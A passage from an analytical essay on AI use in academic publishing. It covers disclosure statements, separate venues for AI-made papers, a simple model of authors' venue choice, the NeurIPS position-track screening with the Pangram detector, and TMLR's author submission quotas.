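Details of how the authors checked the output would be more useful. A template from the *Journal of Econometrics*, quoted by Goldsmith-Pinkham, has blanks for the tool and the reason for using it, but the assurance that the authors "reviewed and edited the content as needed" is already filled in, so everyone who copies the template makes that claim, whether or not they checked anything. In one of the examples from Weaver and colleagues, a particular author reran all the analyses with established scripts and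 validated the results against the raw data. A reviewer could ask to see those scripts. Some researchers consider such documentation an excessive burden, and the consultation has not settled whether to require it.

Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a disclosure form based on their survey. Disclosure would be mandatory for tasks that researchers rated at least 3.5 out of 5, recommended for those between 2.5 and 3.5, and optional for the rest. These thresholds follow opinion in the field, which may not match the risk. Code scored 2.96, so authors could choose not to disclose using AI for it, although Castellacci and colleagues list code among the places where an undetected AI error does the most damage.

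Mathematicians can use CTAN's *mathAIdisclose*, a free add-on for the typesetting system LaTeX, to generate AI-use statements linked to individual theorems, lemmas and definitions. A referee could then see which proofs the AI wrote and check those proofs first.

Better statements could make the penalty worse, since ratings fell when the statement explicitly described an agent's work. Leysen and colleagues therefore suggest that venues collect the statement but consider withholding it from AI reviewers. Wiley already has authors put the statement in the cover letter, where only editors see it. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose masking statements about language help during review, because such statements can reveal that an author is not a native English speaker.

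If the statement is hidden, reviewers lose a useful warning about where to look. An editor could keep the benefit by reading the statement and requesting extra checks, such as rerunning an analysis that an agent wrote, without telling the people who rate the paper why. Hiding the statement can also fail. In the experiment, a few papers mentioned AI use elsewhere, and the reviewers noticed that this didn't match the altered statement.

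A track in which every paper reports agentic work would address the penalty differently, because its papers would not compete with papers that report less AI use. The ranking could still shift, because the reviewers did not penalise all papers equally. When giving only a rating, Argon rated 44 papers lower and 8 higher because of the agent statement. Organisers could reduce these shifts by withholding the details of AI use from reviewers, who would already know from the track roughly what the AI had done.

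At ICLR, such a track would be very large. If 15% of submissions involve agents, as in the sample of 160, the 2027 conference has at least 5,000 such papers, though that estimate could be off by a couple of thousand. The track would protect only the authors who entered it. Someone whose agent ran every experiment could still write that AI "helped" and submit to the main track, where reviewers, on the evidence so far, would not mark the paper down for it.

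## Credit, stigma and an author's choice of venue

Organisers can't force authors to submit to a separate venue. Whether authors do so depends on how much an acceptance there would help them, compared with one at a conference such as ICLR, and on how risky it would be to hide the AI's role to get into the conference.

### What a publication is worth

Publications help researchers win jobs, promotions and grants. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, a set of rules from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), notes that authorship has academic, social and financial implications.

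A venue's prestige depends largely on who else publishes there. *The Publication Choice Problem* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) models a venue's impact as the average standing of its authors, weighted by how many papers each publishes there. In the model, researchers divide limited time among venues to get the most recognition, which changes the averages, and then they choose again. In the simulations, the averages settled within four to seven rounds. A new venue has no authors yet, so the first people to submit have to guess who else will publish there.

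Even in a respected venue, a paper labelled as AI-produced may earn its authors less credit, partly because it is weaker evidence of their ability. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models can generate a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human intervention. They want hiring departments to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination, and to stop treating papers alone as decisive.

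Qi Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would give authors credit only for the parts of a paper that standard AI tools could not reproduce, such as choosing the problem or finding a decisive reformulation. A routine proof that the tools could reproduce would earn no credit even if a person wrote it unaided, so labelling a paper as AI-assisted would not itself reduce the author's credit.

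Readers may also expect less of the research. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) cites a twelve-week experiment in which AI agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies. In blinded comparisons, the studies scored higher than recent human preprints on experimental rigour but lower on novelty and significance. Leading conferences select for significance, so a reader who knows only that AI produced a paper has some reason to guess that it is less significant.

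Stigma adds a loss that the quality of the work doesn't justify. A committee is right to credit candidates only with their own share of a project, but a reviewer who marks down a sound result because an agent found it has misjudged the result. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* found that some AI reviewers lower their ratings when authors disclose an agent's work. The evidence on human reviewers is mixed.

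Lu, Karanjai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Publication*, would keep the two judgements apart. Reviewers would first decide whether a result is sound and new, whoever or whatever produced it. They would then grade the human contribution:

- **A:** an automated system could have produced the work.
- **B:** the work needed human direction at identifiable stages.
- **C:** even formulating the problem was beyond the best system available.

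Each venue would run the best systems on agreed problems and publish the top results in slots reserved for openly automated research, so that reviewers could compare submissions with them. A journal could then publish a valid grade A paper without implying much about the person who submitted it. The scheme would be hard on a student who spent two years on a proof that a new model could have found just before the deadline.

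### Who may be an author

The Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS), a leading theory conference, accepts only humans as authors. Its 2026 *Overview and Call for Papers* holds authors responsible for everything in the submission, including any errors or invented references that an AI tool introduced. It also requires an AI-use statement much like the one at ITCS. STOC adopted a similar policy.

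Most other venues agree on authorship, according to *ACM’s New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), a post by a general co-chair of the 2027 ACM conference on recommender systems. Agents4Science, which required an AI as first author, was an exception.

Under ICMJE's rules, an author must contribute substantially to the conception, design, data or analysis; draft the paper or revise it critically; approve the final version; and agree to be accountable for all of it. An agent can do much of the research and drafting, but ICMJE excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality.

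The best reason to credit an AI is accuracy. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, imagines someone who prompts an AI system hundreds or thousands of times until it produces an argument that seems to prove a new theorem. The person chooses the problem, guides the search and selects the final argument, but the system writes the mathematics. If only the person's name appears on the paper, that person may get credit for a proof they could not have written.

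An AI system doesn't apply for jobs, so credit for a paper is of no use to it, and naming it as an author could let its human co-authors blame it for mistakes. Lu and colleagues compare AI systems with the collaborators of Paul Erdős. Erdős co-authored more than 1,500 papers by sharing problems that other people worked out. Unlike AI systems, those collaborators claimed credit for their work, and they received it as co-authors.

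The objections to listing an AI in the byline seem stronger, because a separate statement like the one FOCS requires can record what the AI did in as much detail as anyone wants. But under the human-only rule, some papers may have no eligible author. A person who asked one broad question and approved the answer might not have contributed enough to meet ICMJE's first criterion, and the AI can't meet the last one. A separate venue could accept such papers under Feige's rule for AI-led work, which requires authors only to understand and defend the work.

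### Loi's journal outside the prestige economy

Michele Loi, a philosopher at the University of Milan, argues that academic publishing requires authors to disclose AI assistance and then penalizes them for it. The disclosure stays with a paper permanently, and any stigma affects its reception from the start, before anyone knows how important the paper will be. Authors lose little by being honest about a minor paper but have the strongest reason to play down the AI's role in one that might make their career, so disclosure is least reliable for the most important work.

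They can do this without lying. An author who explored an argument with a chatbot and then rewrote every sentence may regard the early conversations as just preparation. Another may conclude that their own use was modest compared with that of people who accept whatever a chatbot writes. Terms such as "substantial assistance" are vague enough to allow either interpretation.

A new venue doesn't automatically solve the problem. If its papers count even slightly towards tenure, authors still have a reason to understate what the AI did. If the papers don't count at all, many researchers can't justify spending time on them.

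Loi accepts the second risk. He proposes a journal, or a track within one, that initially stays out of the usual databases and doesn't count towards hiring or promotion. Authors would have to disclose which AI models they used, provide representative prompts and outputs, and describe how the work developed.

Each submission would have two reviewers. One would read only the article and judge it as philosophy. The other would give the author's prompts to a comparable AI system and try to reproduce the main insights and the structure of the argument, though not the wording. If an important insight did not appear, the author might have left a step out of the record. Loi estimates that a basic check would take about an hour and the full procedure five to nine hours, so this kind of review would take more expert time per paper than ordinary review.

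The reproduction test could expose an incomplete record, but it is less useful for showing how much the author contributed. If a model can produce the same argument from a one-line question, the author's twenty pages of prompts might pass the test while adding almost nothing. Reviewers could check for this by also running the model with only the question. Anything that appeared only with the author's prompts would be better evidence of the author's contribution. Reviewers would also need a model of about the same age as the author's, because a newer one might supply a missing insight by itself.

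Loi expects faking a paper's whole development to take more effort than documenting it honestly, but this is doubtful now that an agent can generate a plausible history as easily as a paper. The lack of career rewards is probably a better safeguard, because authors have little to gain by cheating.

It also leaves most authors little reason to submit. Loi answers that some philosophers would take part out of curiosity, and that the journal could gain standing later if mainstream review deteriorated or other fields began to cite its records. He presents these developments as hypotheses to test.

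The curious philosophers Loi describes are a different group from the authors who overload mainstream venues. Someone who generates many papers to collect acceptances wants easy credentials, which this journal would withhold, and Loi expects such people to stay away. With a few dozen committed authors, the journal could still teach philosophers a lot about working with AI, which is his main aim, but it would barely reduce the reviewing elsewhere. Loi wrote his own article proposing the journal for publication in a traditional journal.

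### When an author would move

A simple model shows what a separate venue has to overcome. Consider an author with a heavily AI-made paper who would conceal the AI's role in a mainstream venue. Let *q* be the chance of acceptance and *V* the value of an acceptance to the author, with the subscript m for the mainstream venue and s for the separate one. Let *d* be the chance that the mainstream venue catches the false declaration and *P* the penalty. The author does better at the separate venue if

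*q*ₛ*V*ₛ > *q*ₘ*V*ₘ − *dP*

The following values are invented for illustration. A mainstream acceptance is worth ten times as much as one at the separate venue (*V*ₘ = 10, *V*ₛ = 1) but is much harder to get (*q*ₘ = 0.15, *q*ₛ = 0.5), and the penalty is 4.

| | *d* = 0.05 | *d* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream venue | 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 | 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3 |
| Separate venue | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Author's choice | Mainstream | Separate |

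The author switches to the separate venue when the chance of being caught passes 25%. If that chance stays at 5%, making the separate venue easier to get into doesn't change the author's choice, because even guaranteed acceptance would be worth only 1. The author would switch if an acceptance there were worth more than 2.6, about a quarter of the value of a mainstream one. The author would also switch if mainstream reviewers became good enough at rejecting such papers that *q*ₘ fell below 0.07.

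The expected penalty seems low now. Kretschmer reports that authors who broke the disclosure rules at SODA, the algorithms conference, rarely faced discipline. ICLR warns that a substantial falsehood produced by a language model might lead to desk rejection, but that is a minor setback for an author who can generate another paper by the next deadline.

The value of an acceptance also depends on what else the venue accepts. Bichler and Gopal's model multiplies the value of a fully credible endorsement by the share of endorsed papers that are genuine contributions. Suppose a fully credible acceptance at the separate venue is worth 2 and half of the accepted papers are genuine, so *V*ₛ is 1, as above. If the genuine share falls to one in five, *V*ₛ falls to 0.4 and submitting there is worth 0.2. The author then goes back to the mainstream venue even when the chance of being caught is 30%. As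 genuine authors leave, the share falls further. Bichler and Gopal show that a venue's credibility can collapse suddenly when the amount of junk passes a threshold.

The model by Wang and colleagues gives a more hopeful result. With only two types of researcher, it has a single equilibrium, so a venue's early reputation doesn't affect its final standing. But every researcher in this model keeps publishing at least a little in every venue that has any standing. Real authors can abandon a venue completely, which makes collapse a more realistic risk for a new one.

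### Three kinds of author

Authors whose papers are heavily AI-made differ in how carefully they check their work and in what they have to lose. In the next table, also illustrative, *d* is 0.05 for authors who conceal the AI's role, and the other values are unchanged except where stated.

| Author | Changed values | Mainstream | Separate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and open | *d* = 0, *V*ₘ = 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Separate |
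| Careful but afraid of stigma | *P* = 25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Separate |
| Careless | *P* = 1, *q*ₛ = 0.1 | 1.45 | 0.1 | Mainstream |

Careful and open authors check their results and report the AI's role, so they have no false declaration to worry about. With the original *V*ₘ of 10, they would still choose the mainstream, by 1.5 to 0.5. They might move if another mainstream acceptance meant little to them, as for a professor with tenure, or if they especially wanted readers interested in how they had worked with AI. Even then, they would probably still send their best papers to the mainstream. In the table, a paper would stay there if its chance of mainstream acceptance were above 25%.

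Authors in the second group check their work just as carefully but would rather understate the AI's role than face prejudice. Being found out would badly damage their reputations, so a venue that treats heavy AI use as normal could appeal to them. But the venue's label would appear with the paper on their CVs, and the refusal of some workshop authors to have their abstracts printed as examples suggests that many people dislike such exposure. If the label pushed *V*ₛ below 0.5, these authors would stay with mainstream venues.

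Careless authors haven't verified their papers and often have little reputation to lose. A separate venue that checks submissions properly would probably reject their papers, while a busy mainstream reviewer might not. Even if mainstream reviewers caught 30% of these papers, the authors' expected return from a mainstream venue would be 1.2, twelve times their expected return from the separate venue.

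Kretschmer's experience at SODA shows why they might take the chance. One low-quality, AI-heavy submission received positive scores from experts who had read its polished opening but not the later proofs, which had no substance. The team, which had never read its own submission, told the reviewers it wanted to see whether AI-generated papers could get past human referees and planned to use the reviewers' comments to train the model that wrote the paper. It could not have run that experiment at a separate venue with AI reviewers.

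The separate venue could therefore attract careful, openly AI-assisted work while unchecked output still went to mainstream venues. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, including 150 careful ones made with heavy AI use and 100 careless ones. If all 150 careful papers leave, the careless share rises from 10% to just under 12%. Reviewers have fewer papers to read, but the papers that left were probably among the easiest to check because their authors had documented the work. The conference also loses its best examples of honest disclosure, and the few remaining authors who openly describe what an AI agent did may attract more suspicion.

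### Submitting to both venues

In the model, an author has one paper and must choose between the venues. An author who can produce another paper with very little time or money doesn't have to choose. Lu and colleagues write that a determined researcher with current systems can generate hundreds of candidate papers a year. Such an author would submit to the separate venue whenever the expected benefit justified the little time and money needed to produce and submit a paper. They would also keep submitting to the mainstream as before, so mainstream reviewers would have no less work. With a 5% chance of being caught, the two submissions together are worth 1.8.

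If a venue lets authors resubmit their papers elsewhere, as Agents4Science did, they can submit to two venues without writing a second paper. An exclusive-submission rule would stop this. FOCS already refuses papers that authors have also submitted to a journal or to another conference with published proceedings. But its rule covers only the same or essentially the same work, so an author could have an agent write a sufficiently different paper for the other venue.

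Exclusivity would also make the separate venue less attractive. Authors who had to choose would stay in the mainstream as long as they were unlikely to be caught, so the separate venue might receive few submissions. Without exclusivity, however, the separate venue adds to the total amount of reviewing. Quotas on each author's submissions would force a choice more effectively if the venues counted submissions jointly.

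The separate venue could instead check papers thoroughly and let authors take the reports to a mainstream conference, much as ACL Rolling Review does with its reviews. Reviewers there could rely on these checks instead of repeating them, and spend their time on whether the finding mattered.

### Recognition for well-documented work

Another way to attract authors is to make acceptance at the separate venue worth more. Castellacci and colleagues argue that a researcher who uses AI openly and produces strong work should face no penalty. They think disclosure could come to be seen as a sign of rigour rather than an admission of fault, but only if the journals that confer prestige act together.

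Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, urges mathematicians not to wait for coordinated reform. Harlev argues that hiring committees should state in their current job advertisements which activities they expect to remain valuable as AI improves, then give those activities substantial weight. Journals and conferences, especially small ones that can change quickly, should reward the work they want through publications and awards. Such separate changes are easier to start, but one department's policy affects only the people who hope to work there.

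An established conference could give AI-produced papers more value immediately by publishing them under its own name, as Lu and colleagues propose with their reserved slots. If an acceptance there were worth 3, the author in the first example would prefer the new track even with only a 5% chance of being caught in the main one, because submitting to the new track would be worth 1.5 on average and submitting to the main one 1.3. But Loi's problem would return, because authors would again have a reason to misdescribe how they had produced a paper if publishing it helped their careers.

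The venue would need evidence that careful authors can easily provide and careless ones would find hard to fake. *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* recommends complete research logs, including failed runs, discarded results and the comparison methods that an agent rejected. An agent could invent the logs too, so someone independent would have to rerun at least part of the work.

The model by Wang and colleagues suggests why such requirements could help a venue's reputation. If publishing in one venue rather than another were no harder for weak researchers than for strong ones, relative to their abilities, every venue would end up with the same average standing. Requiring such a rerun could set a venue for AI-produced research apart, because authors who had already tested their code would need little extra work to prepare, while those who had never opened it would have to start checking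 it or submit elsewhere.

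## Using text detectors to enforce a human-written track

Careless authors have little reason to leave mainstream venues unless those venues get better at catching them. In 2026, the position-paper track at NeurIPS tried to do this with Pangram, the AI-text detector that the interpretability workshop's chairs later used. The track's chairs, Alex Lu, Seth Lazar and David Rugamer, rejected 178 of 969 submissions without review and asked for evidence of how another 123 had been written.

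### The rule and the first scan

When they submitted a paper, authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the track's rule. The rule allowed them to use AI in the research, but for little more than copy-editing in the text.

The NeurIPS chairs accept that authors can use AI responsibly by verifying every line and using the model only to rephrase human ideas. But readers can't tell such a paper from one whose author did neither, so reviewers would have to rely on authors' declarations. The chairs thought declarations were not enough because so many submissions had apparently broken the rule. They also saw little benefit to the research community in having AI write papers that consist of argument.

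They first ran Pangram with its default windows of 250 to 350 words. To their surprise, it flagged every window in 273 papers (28.2%), for a score of 100%. They then compared the track with other sets of papers:

| Papers | Number | Scoring at least 50% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
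| NeurIPS dataset papers, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS dataset papers, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, publishes papers that resemble position papers. Its 2022 papers came out before ChatGPT, so a high score from a text detector on any of them would have been an error.

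The 2026 dataset papers are the fairest comparison, because both groups are submissions from the same year. Position papers were about 13 times as likely to score 100%, perhaps because they need no experiments, which makes them easy to generate. The FAccT papers had all been through selection, which probably removed some of the machine-written ones. The increase since 2025 may also be overstated. The track received 657 submissions that year and NeurIPS desk-rejected 140 of them, so the 536 papers in the comparison may exclude many of the weakest.

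### Smaller windows and the decision thresholds

With long windows, a few machine-written sentences might be enough to get 300 words flagged. An author who let a model rewrite a little of every page could then score 100% without having broken the rule. The chairs therefore tried windows of about 100 and 50 words. Shorter windows locate AI text more precisely but give the detector less to go on, so the chairs tested all three sizes on ten "position papers" that they had ChatGPT generate:

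| Window | Average score | Papers scoring at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| About 100 words | 91% | 7 of 10 |
| About 50 words | 61.8% | 0 of 10 |

They chose 100 words. The share of submissions scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, and the share scoring 100% fell from 28.2% to about 2%.

Some of this fall comes from the detector becoming less sensitive, since three of the ten fully generated papers also dropped below 90%. But if all the high-scoring submissions had been like those ten, about 30% of submissions would still have scored 90% or more. So most of the submissions that fell below 90% were probably mixtures of human and machine writing.

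The chairs combined the new scores with what they knew about the authors:

| Score | Further condition | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | 77 | Rejected |
| At least 80% | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one scoring this high, or had another desk rejection | 79 | Rejected |
| At least 50% | The authors declared no AI use or made no declaration | 22 | Rejected |
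| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Asked for evidence |

About 123 papers scored 90% or more, so the chairs presumably counted some of them in the second and third rows. The last row also contains 123 papers, but they are different ones.

These thresholds left a lot of apparently machine-written text in the track. With 100-word windows, 62.3% of submissions, or about 605 papers, scored at least 50%. The chairs acted against the 301 that looked machine-written almost throughout, but about 300 others went on to review, making up nearly half of the papers that the chairs left alone.

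### How detectors fail

Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, on the theory that machines choose more predictable words than people. Formal academic prose is also predictable. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on manuscripts written before ChatGPT by researchers working in a second language. The false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts that a detector flags, ranged from 0% to 100%. Four detectors based on word statistics flagged nearly every manuscript.

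Pangram, which wasn't in that test, is a classifier trained on examples of human and machine writing. It very rarely flags text that people wrote without AI. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran version 3.3.2, which NeurIPS used, on 5,000 scientific abstracts published between 2009 and 2018, and it flagged one. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a newer version flagged 2 of 20,100 older web pages. Bradley Emi of Pangram reports an error rate of 1 in 100,000 for arXiv papers, in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (2025).

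These figures depend on which labels count as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives on essays from before ChatGPT when it counted only the label "AI", but many more when it also counted "mixed". In trials of a later version of Pangram, *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) found that identical sentences changed category when the text around them changed.

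Pangram misses machine-written text much more often than it wrongly flags human writing. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 language models reduce abstracts to their key points and then write new abstracts from those points. Pangram labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's versions as fully human-written, and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, a more recent model from Meta. An author's chance of being caught could depend heavily on which model they used.

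To find out why, Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors on each company's earlier models, setting them to flag 1% of human abstracts. These detectors usually caught more than 85% of the next model's rewrites, but only 26.6% of GPT-5's and 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. These two models differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary.

Retraining helped, but there was a trade-off between catching rewrites and wrongly flagging human abstracts. Separate detectors for each of the 23 models together caught almost every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all the models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A conference that uses a detector for years also has to keep revalidating it. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 in September 2026, a few months after NeurIPS used it.

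Authors can also deliberately evade detection. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram flagged fewer than 4% of machine-rewritten abstracts after they had gone through a "humanizer", a program that disguises machine text.

### Permitted editing

NeurIPS allowed authors to use AI for copy-editing, so the chairs also had to know whether Pangram flags edited prose. They took one passage of about 100 words from each of ten FAccT 2022 papers and had GPT-5.5 change it in ways ranging from correcting the spelling to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged none of the permitted uses but did flag the clearly forbidden ones. When GPT-5.5 completed a truncated passage, Pangram never flagged the result if the model had written 20% or less of it.

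This is encouraging, but ten passages is a very small sample. Even if Pangram flagged a quarter of all copy-edited passages, it would flag none out of ten about 6% of the time.

Karr and colleagues got a much worse result with 642 published abstracts. They asked a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, to improve the prose and make it sound more human. Pangram 3.2 had flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged 64% of the rewritten ones. It flagged 80% of the rewritten abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Changing the threshold made little difference.

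The prompt in this study allowed more than grammar correction, so the rewrites resemble what the NeurIPS chairs call heavy copy-editing, which they consider only borderline permissible. The two studies' findings on proofreading may therefore be consistent. But an author who asked a model to polish every paragraph, and sincerely considered this copy-editing, could have received a very high score.

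### Objections to the screening

One objection is that the chairs validated the detector on the wrong kind of text. The NeurIPS position paper track began in 2025, so it has no papers from before ChatGPT, and the chairs used published FAccT papers instead. Finding no false positives in 159 papers is still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 1.9%. The chairs also reported scores for these papers only for the default windows, although they based their decisions on shorter ones.

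The chairs reply that they set conservative thresholds to minimise false positives. Such thresholds protect well against random mistakes. A paper of 8,000 words has about 80 short windows, and Pangram would have to misclassify 64 of them for an entirely human-written paper to score 80%. The thresholds protect less well if the errors have a common cause, such as an unusual style or a model's light edits to every page, because the same mistake could then recur throughout the paper.

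The rule about authors with another desk rejection also has a weakness, because both high scores can have the same cause. If an author's style causes one false positive, it will probably cause another, so the second high score adds little evidence of wrongdoing. The track could also reject a paper that followed its rules because a co-author broke them in another paper.

Another problem is that the chairs set a lower threshold for authors who declared no AI use. They acted on a score of 50% for these authors, but required at least 80% for those who admitted using AI for copy-editing. A false declaration is a further offence, which would justify the lower threshold if the detector were right, but the score was also the evidence that the declaration was false. Authors who really had written without AI were therefore most at risk from a detector error and could not use their attestation as a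 defence. The lower threshold also encourages authors to declare some AI use just to be safe. The chairs say that so many papers appeared to break the rule that they could not take declarations at face value.

Second-language writers might also be at greater risk. Many detectors are prone to wrongly flagging their prose as AI-generated, although *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that Pangram 3.3, released in May 2026, makes this error less often than earlier versions. Second-language writers also have more reason to use help that could trigger a flag. For example, a researcher might write a whole paper in Korean and have a model translate it, so that nearly all the English wording would be the model's even though every idea was the researcher's. The chairs class translation as borderline permissible, but if such a paper scored above 90%, its author would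 have had no ordinary right of appeal.

### Version histories as evidence

Authors in the 80% to 90% group could appeal by 15 June 2026. They had to provide an online version of the paper with its editing history and mark three versions in that history: a draft from before they used AI, the text just after the most substantive AI edits, and the submitted paper. They then had to show that the AI edits had added no new substantive content and that people had verified the result. The chairs would consider equivalent evidence if authors gave good reasons for using it. They expect this kind of record to become standard.

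A version history is better evidence than a detector score because it shows how the text developed, which authors can discuss. Honest authors who already write in an online editor can provide one with very little effort, but people who work offline may have only a few saved files. An agent could fake a version history, as it could the records that Loi's journal would require, but that takes more effort than ticking a box.

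The first-draft requirement also doesn't quite match the rule. Authors could use AI in their research, but the draft had to show that they had developed the substantive content "independent of AI". An author who took a counterargument from a chatbot and wrote it up themselves seems to have followed the rule, but could have trouble producing the required evidence.

The chairs defend putting the burden of proof on authors. They argue that authors who use AI extensively should document their process, because the community should not have to do the work of distinguishing careful users from careless ones. The chairs do not appear to have published the outcome of the appeals, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 123 authors had complied. That number would have been valuable evidence about the detector's errors in this range.

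### How many innocent authors

Suppose that 600 of the submissions followed the rule. The expected number of wrongly flagged papers is 600 multiplied by the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Compliant papers flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6, or about one |
| 0.5% | 3 |
| 2% | 12 |

The chairs cite audits that put the rate of false accusations below 0.1%, while the FAccT test is consistent with a rate of up to about 2%. An independent audit described in Chicago Booth's *Digital inkpot* proposes that institutions set their own limit on false accusations, such as 0.5%, and compare detectors at that limit.

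Even twelve would be only 4% of the 301 papers that the chairs acted against, because so many submissions seem to have broken the rule. The proportion can be much higher where violations are rare. If a share *v* of papers breaks the rule, and the detector catches a share *t* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the innocent share of flagged papers is

*f*(1 − *v*) / [*f*(1 − *v*) + *tv*]

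*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) gives an example with 20,000 submissions and a detector that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant papers. If 5% of submissions break the rule, the detector flags 800 guilty papers and 190 innocent ones. If only 1% do, it flags 160 guilty papers and 198 innocent ones. So as a venue deters more violations, a larger share of the authors it accuses are innocent, even though the detector's error rates haven't changed.

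Permitted editing could matter more than any of these rates. If 200 of the 600 compliant authors had a model polish their whole paper, and Pangram scored a tenth of those papers high enough for the chairs to act, 20 papers would be wrongly flagged from this editing alone.

### Machine-written prose and unchecked research

Jessica, who writes for a Columbia University statistics blog, asks in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026) when a conference should reject a paper just because a detector flags it. In her simple model, 40% of authors do their own thinking and writing, 40% leave much of both to AI, and 20% have their own ideas but let AI write them up. A nearly perfect detector flags the last two groups, so two-thirds of flagged papers come from authors who left much of the thinking to AI.

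If wrongly rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting an unacceptable one through, a conference should reject flagged papers only if more than two-thirds of them are unacceptable. In the model, the share is exactly two-thirds. If the group with their own ideas grew from 20% to 25% and the group who write unaided shrank by the same amount, the share would fall to 62%, and rejecting papers on the flag alone would do more harm than good.

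The NeurIPS chairs didn't have to distinguish between these two groups because their rule barred both from having AI write the paper. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia point out that detecting machine-written text is the right test only where the rule bans such text. Pangram couldn't enforce Feige's tracks for theory papers because those tracks depend on how much the AI contributed to the results.

A text detector also can't show whether anyone checked the work. A venue that relied on detector scores could reject a paper because a model wrote it up, even if the author had rerun every experiment. It could also pass a paper that an agent drafted if the author had rewritten the text without ever opening the code.

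Questioning authors tests something closer to what reviewers care about. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes an experiment at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in August 2026. For ten papers due for desk rejection, Nihar Shah, one of the journal's editors-in-chief, invited the authors to a conversation. One team withdrew its paper, one author was too busy and another didn't turn up.

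Shah spoke to the other seven papers' authors about their problem setting, notation, results and design choices. For three papers, the authors couldn't answer even basic questions, and the journal rejected all ten. Since Shah had chosen papers that already looked bad, the result doesn't show how common such authors are. But the conversations exposed a lack of understanding that no text detector measures. An author who had used AI heavily but knew the work could have passed.

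### Acting on concrete evidence

ICLR gave detectors a smaller role at its 2026 conference. It used them to pick out papers for area chairs to examine, and promised to act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence of a problem, such as a false claim or an invented reference. An author accused of inventing a reference can produce the source, but has no similar way to refute a detector score.

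Having area chairs check flagged papers takes more expert time. Emi reports that 9% of the roughly 19,000 ICLR submissions had more than half of their text flagged. At 20 minutes each, checking these 1,700 or so papers would take nearly 600 hours.

Like arXiv's rule on unchecked output, it catches only visible carelessness. An invented reference proves that nobody checked that entry, but it is much weaker evidence about the experiments. Jessica reports that an independent analysis found at least 53 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers with one or more invented references, and that computer scientists disagree about whether conferences should reject such papers or allow corrections.

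A venue can also enforce a ban on AI-written text without a general-purpose detector, as ICML did in 2026 for reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference caught 506 of these reviewers, who had written 795 reviews, and that a person verified every case. ICML rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers were among those caught.

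*Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad* (2026), by the journal editor Kevin Munger, argues for rejecting bad papers because of their quality, with less concern for where they came from. Over two months, Munger received three review requests for papers that seemed largely or substantially machine-written and had missing or incomplete AI-use statements. The journals' editors said they would not act on the statements, but that Munger could raise the concern in a critical review.

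In 2025, the NeurIPS position-paper track worked much as Munger recommends. People read the submissions and desk-rejected 21% of them for falling short of the call for papers, slightly more than the 18.4% that the chairs rejected with Pangram's help in 2026. Rejecting papers for poor quality avoids false accusations of AI use, but somebody has to read every paper, and the track received almost 50% more submissions in 2026.

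## Submission limits, public names and bans as alternatives

Mainstream venues can also protect reviewers without finding out how a paper was made. They can limit how many papers each author submits, publish the author names on rejected papers, or ban people who submit unchecked output. These measures don't depend on truthful AI-use statements, and they don't require authors to give up the prestige of a mainstream venue.

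### TMLR's author quota

At *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), single-author submissions increased 13-fold in one year. The journal now gives every author an annual submission budget, and each paper uses part of each listed author's budget. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, someone who always writes alone can submit two papers a year, and someone whose papers all have nine authors can submit nine.

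Consider a researcher who submits one solo paper and four nine-author papers. They use

1/2 + 4 × 1/9 = 17/18

of the budget, so TMLR allows all five. A fifth nine-author paper would bring the total to 19/18, and the journal would refuse it. Because every author needs enough budget left, this researcher's eight colleagues couldn't submit that paper either, unless they waited until the next year.

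Desk-rejected papers also count against the quota. Reviewers and action editors, who handle submissions much as area chairs do, get twice the usual quota. Anyone who opens a second account to get around the quota risks a lifetime ban.

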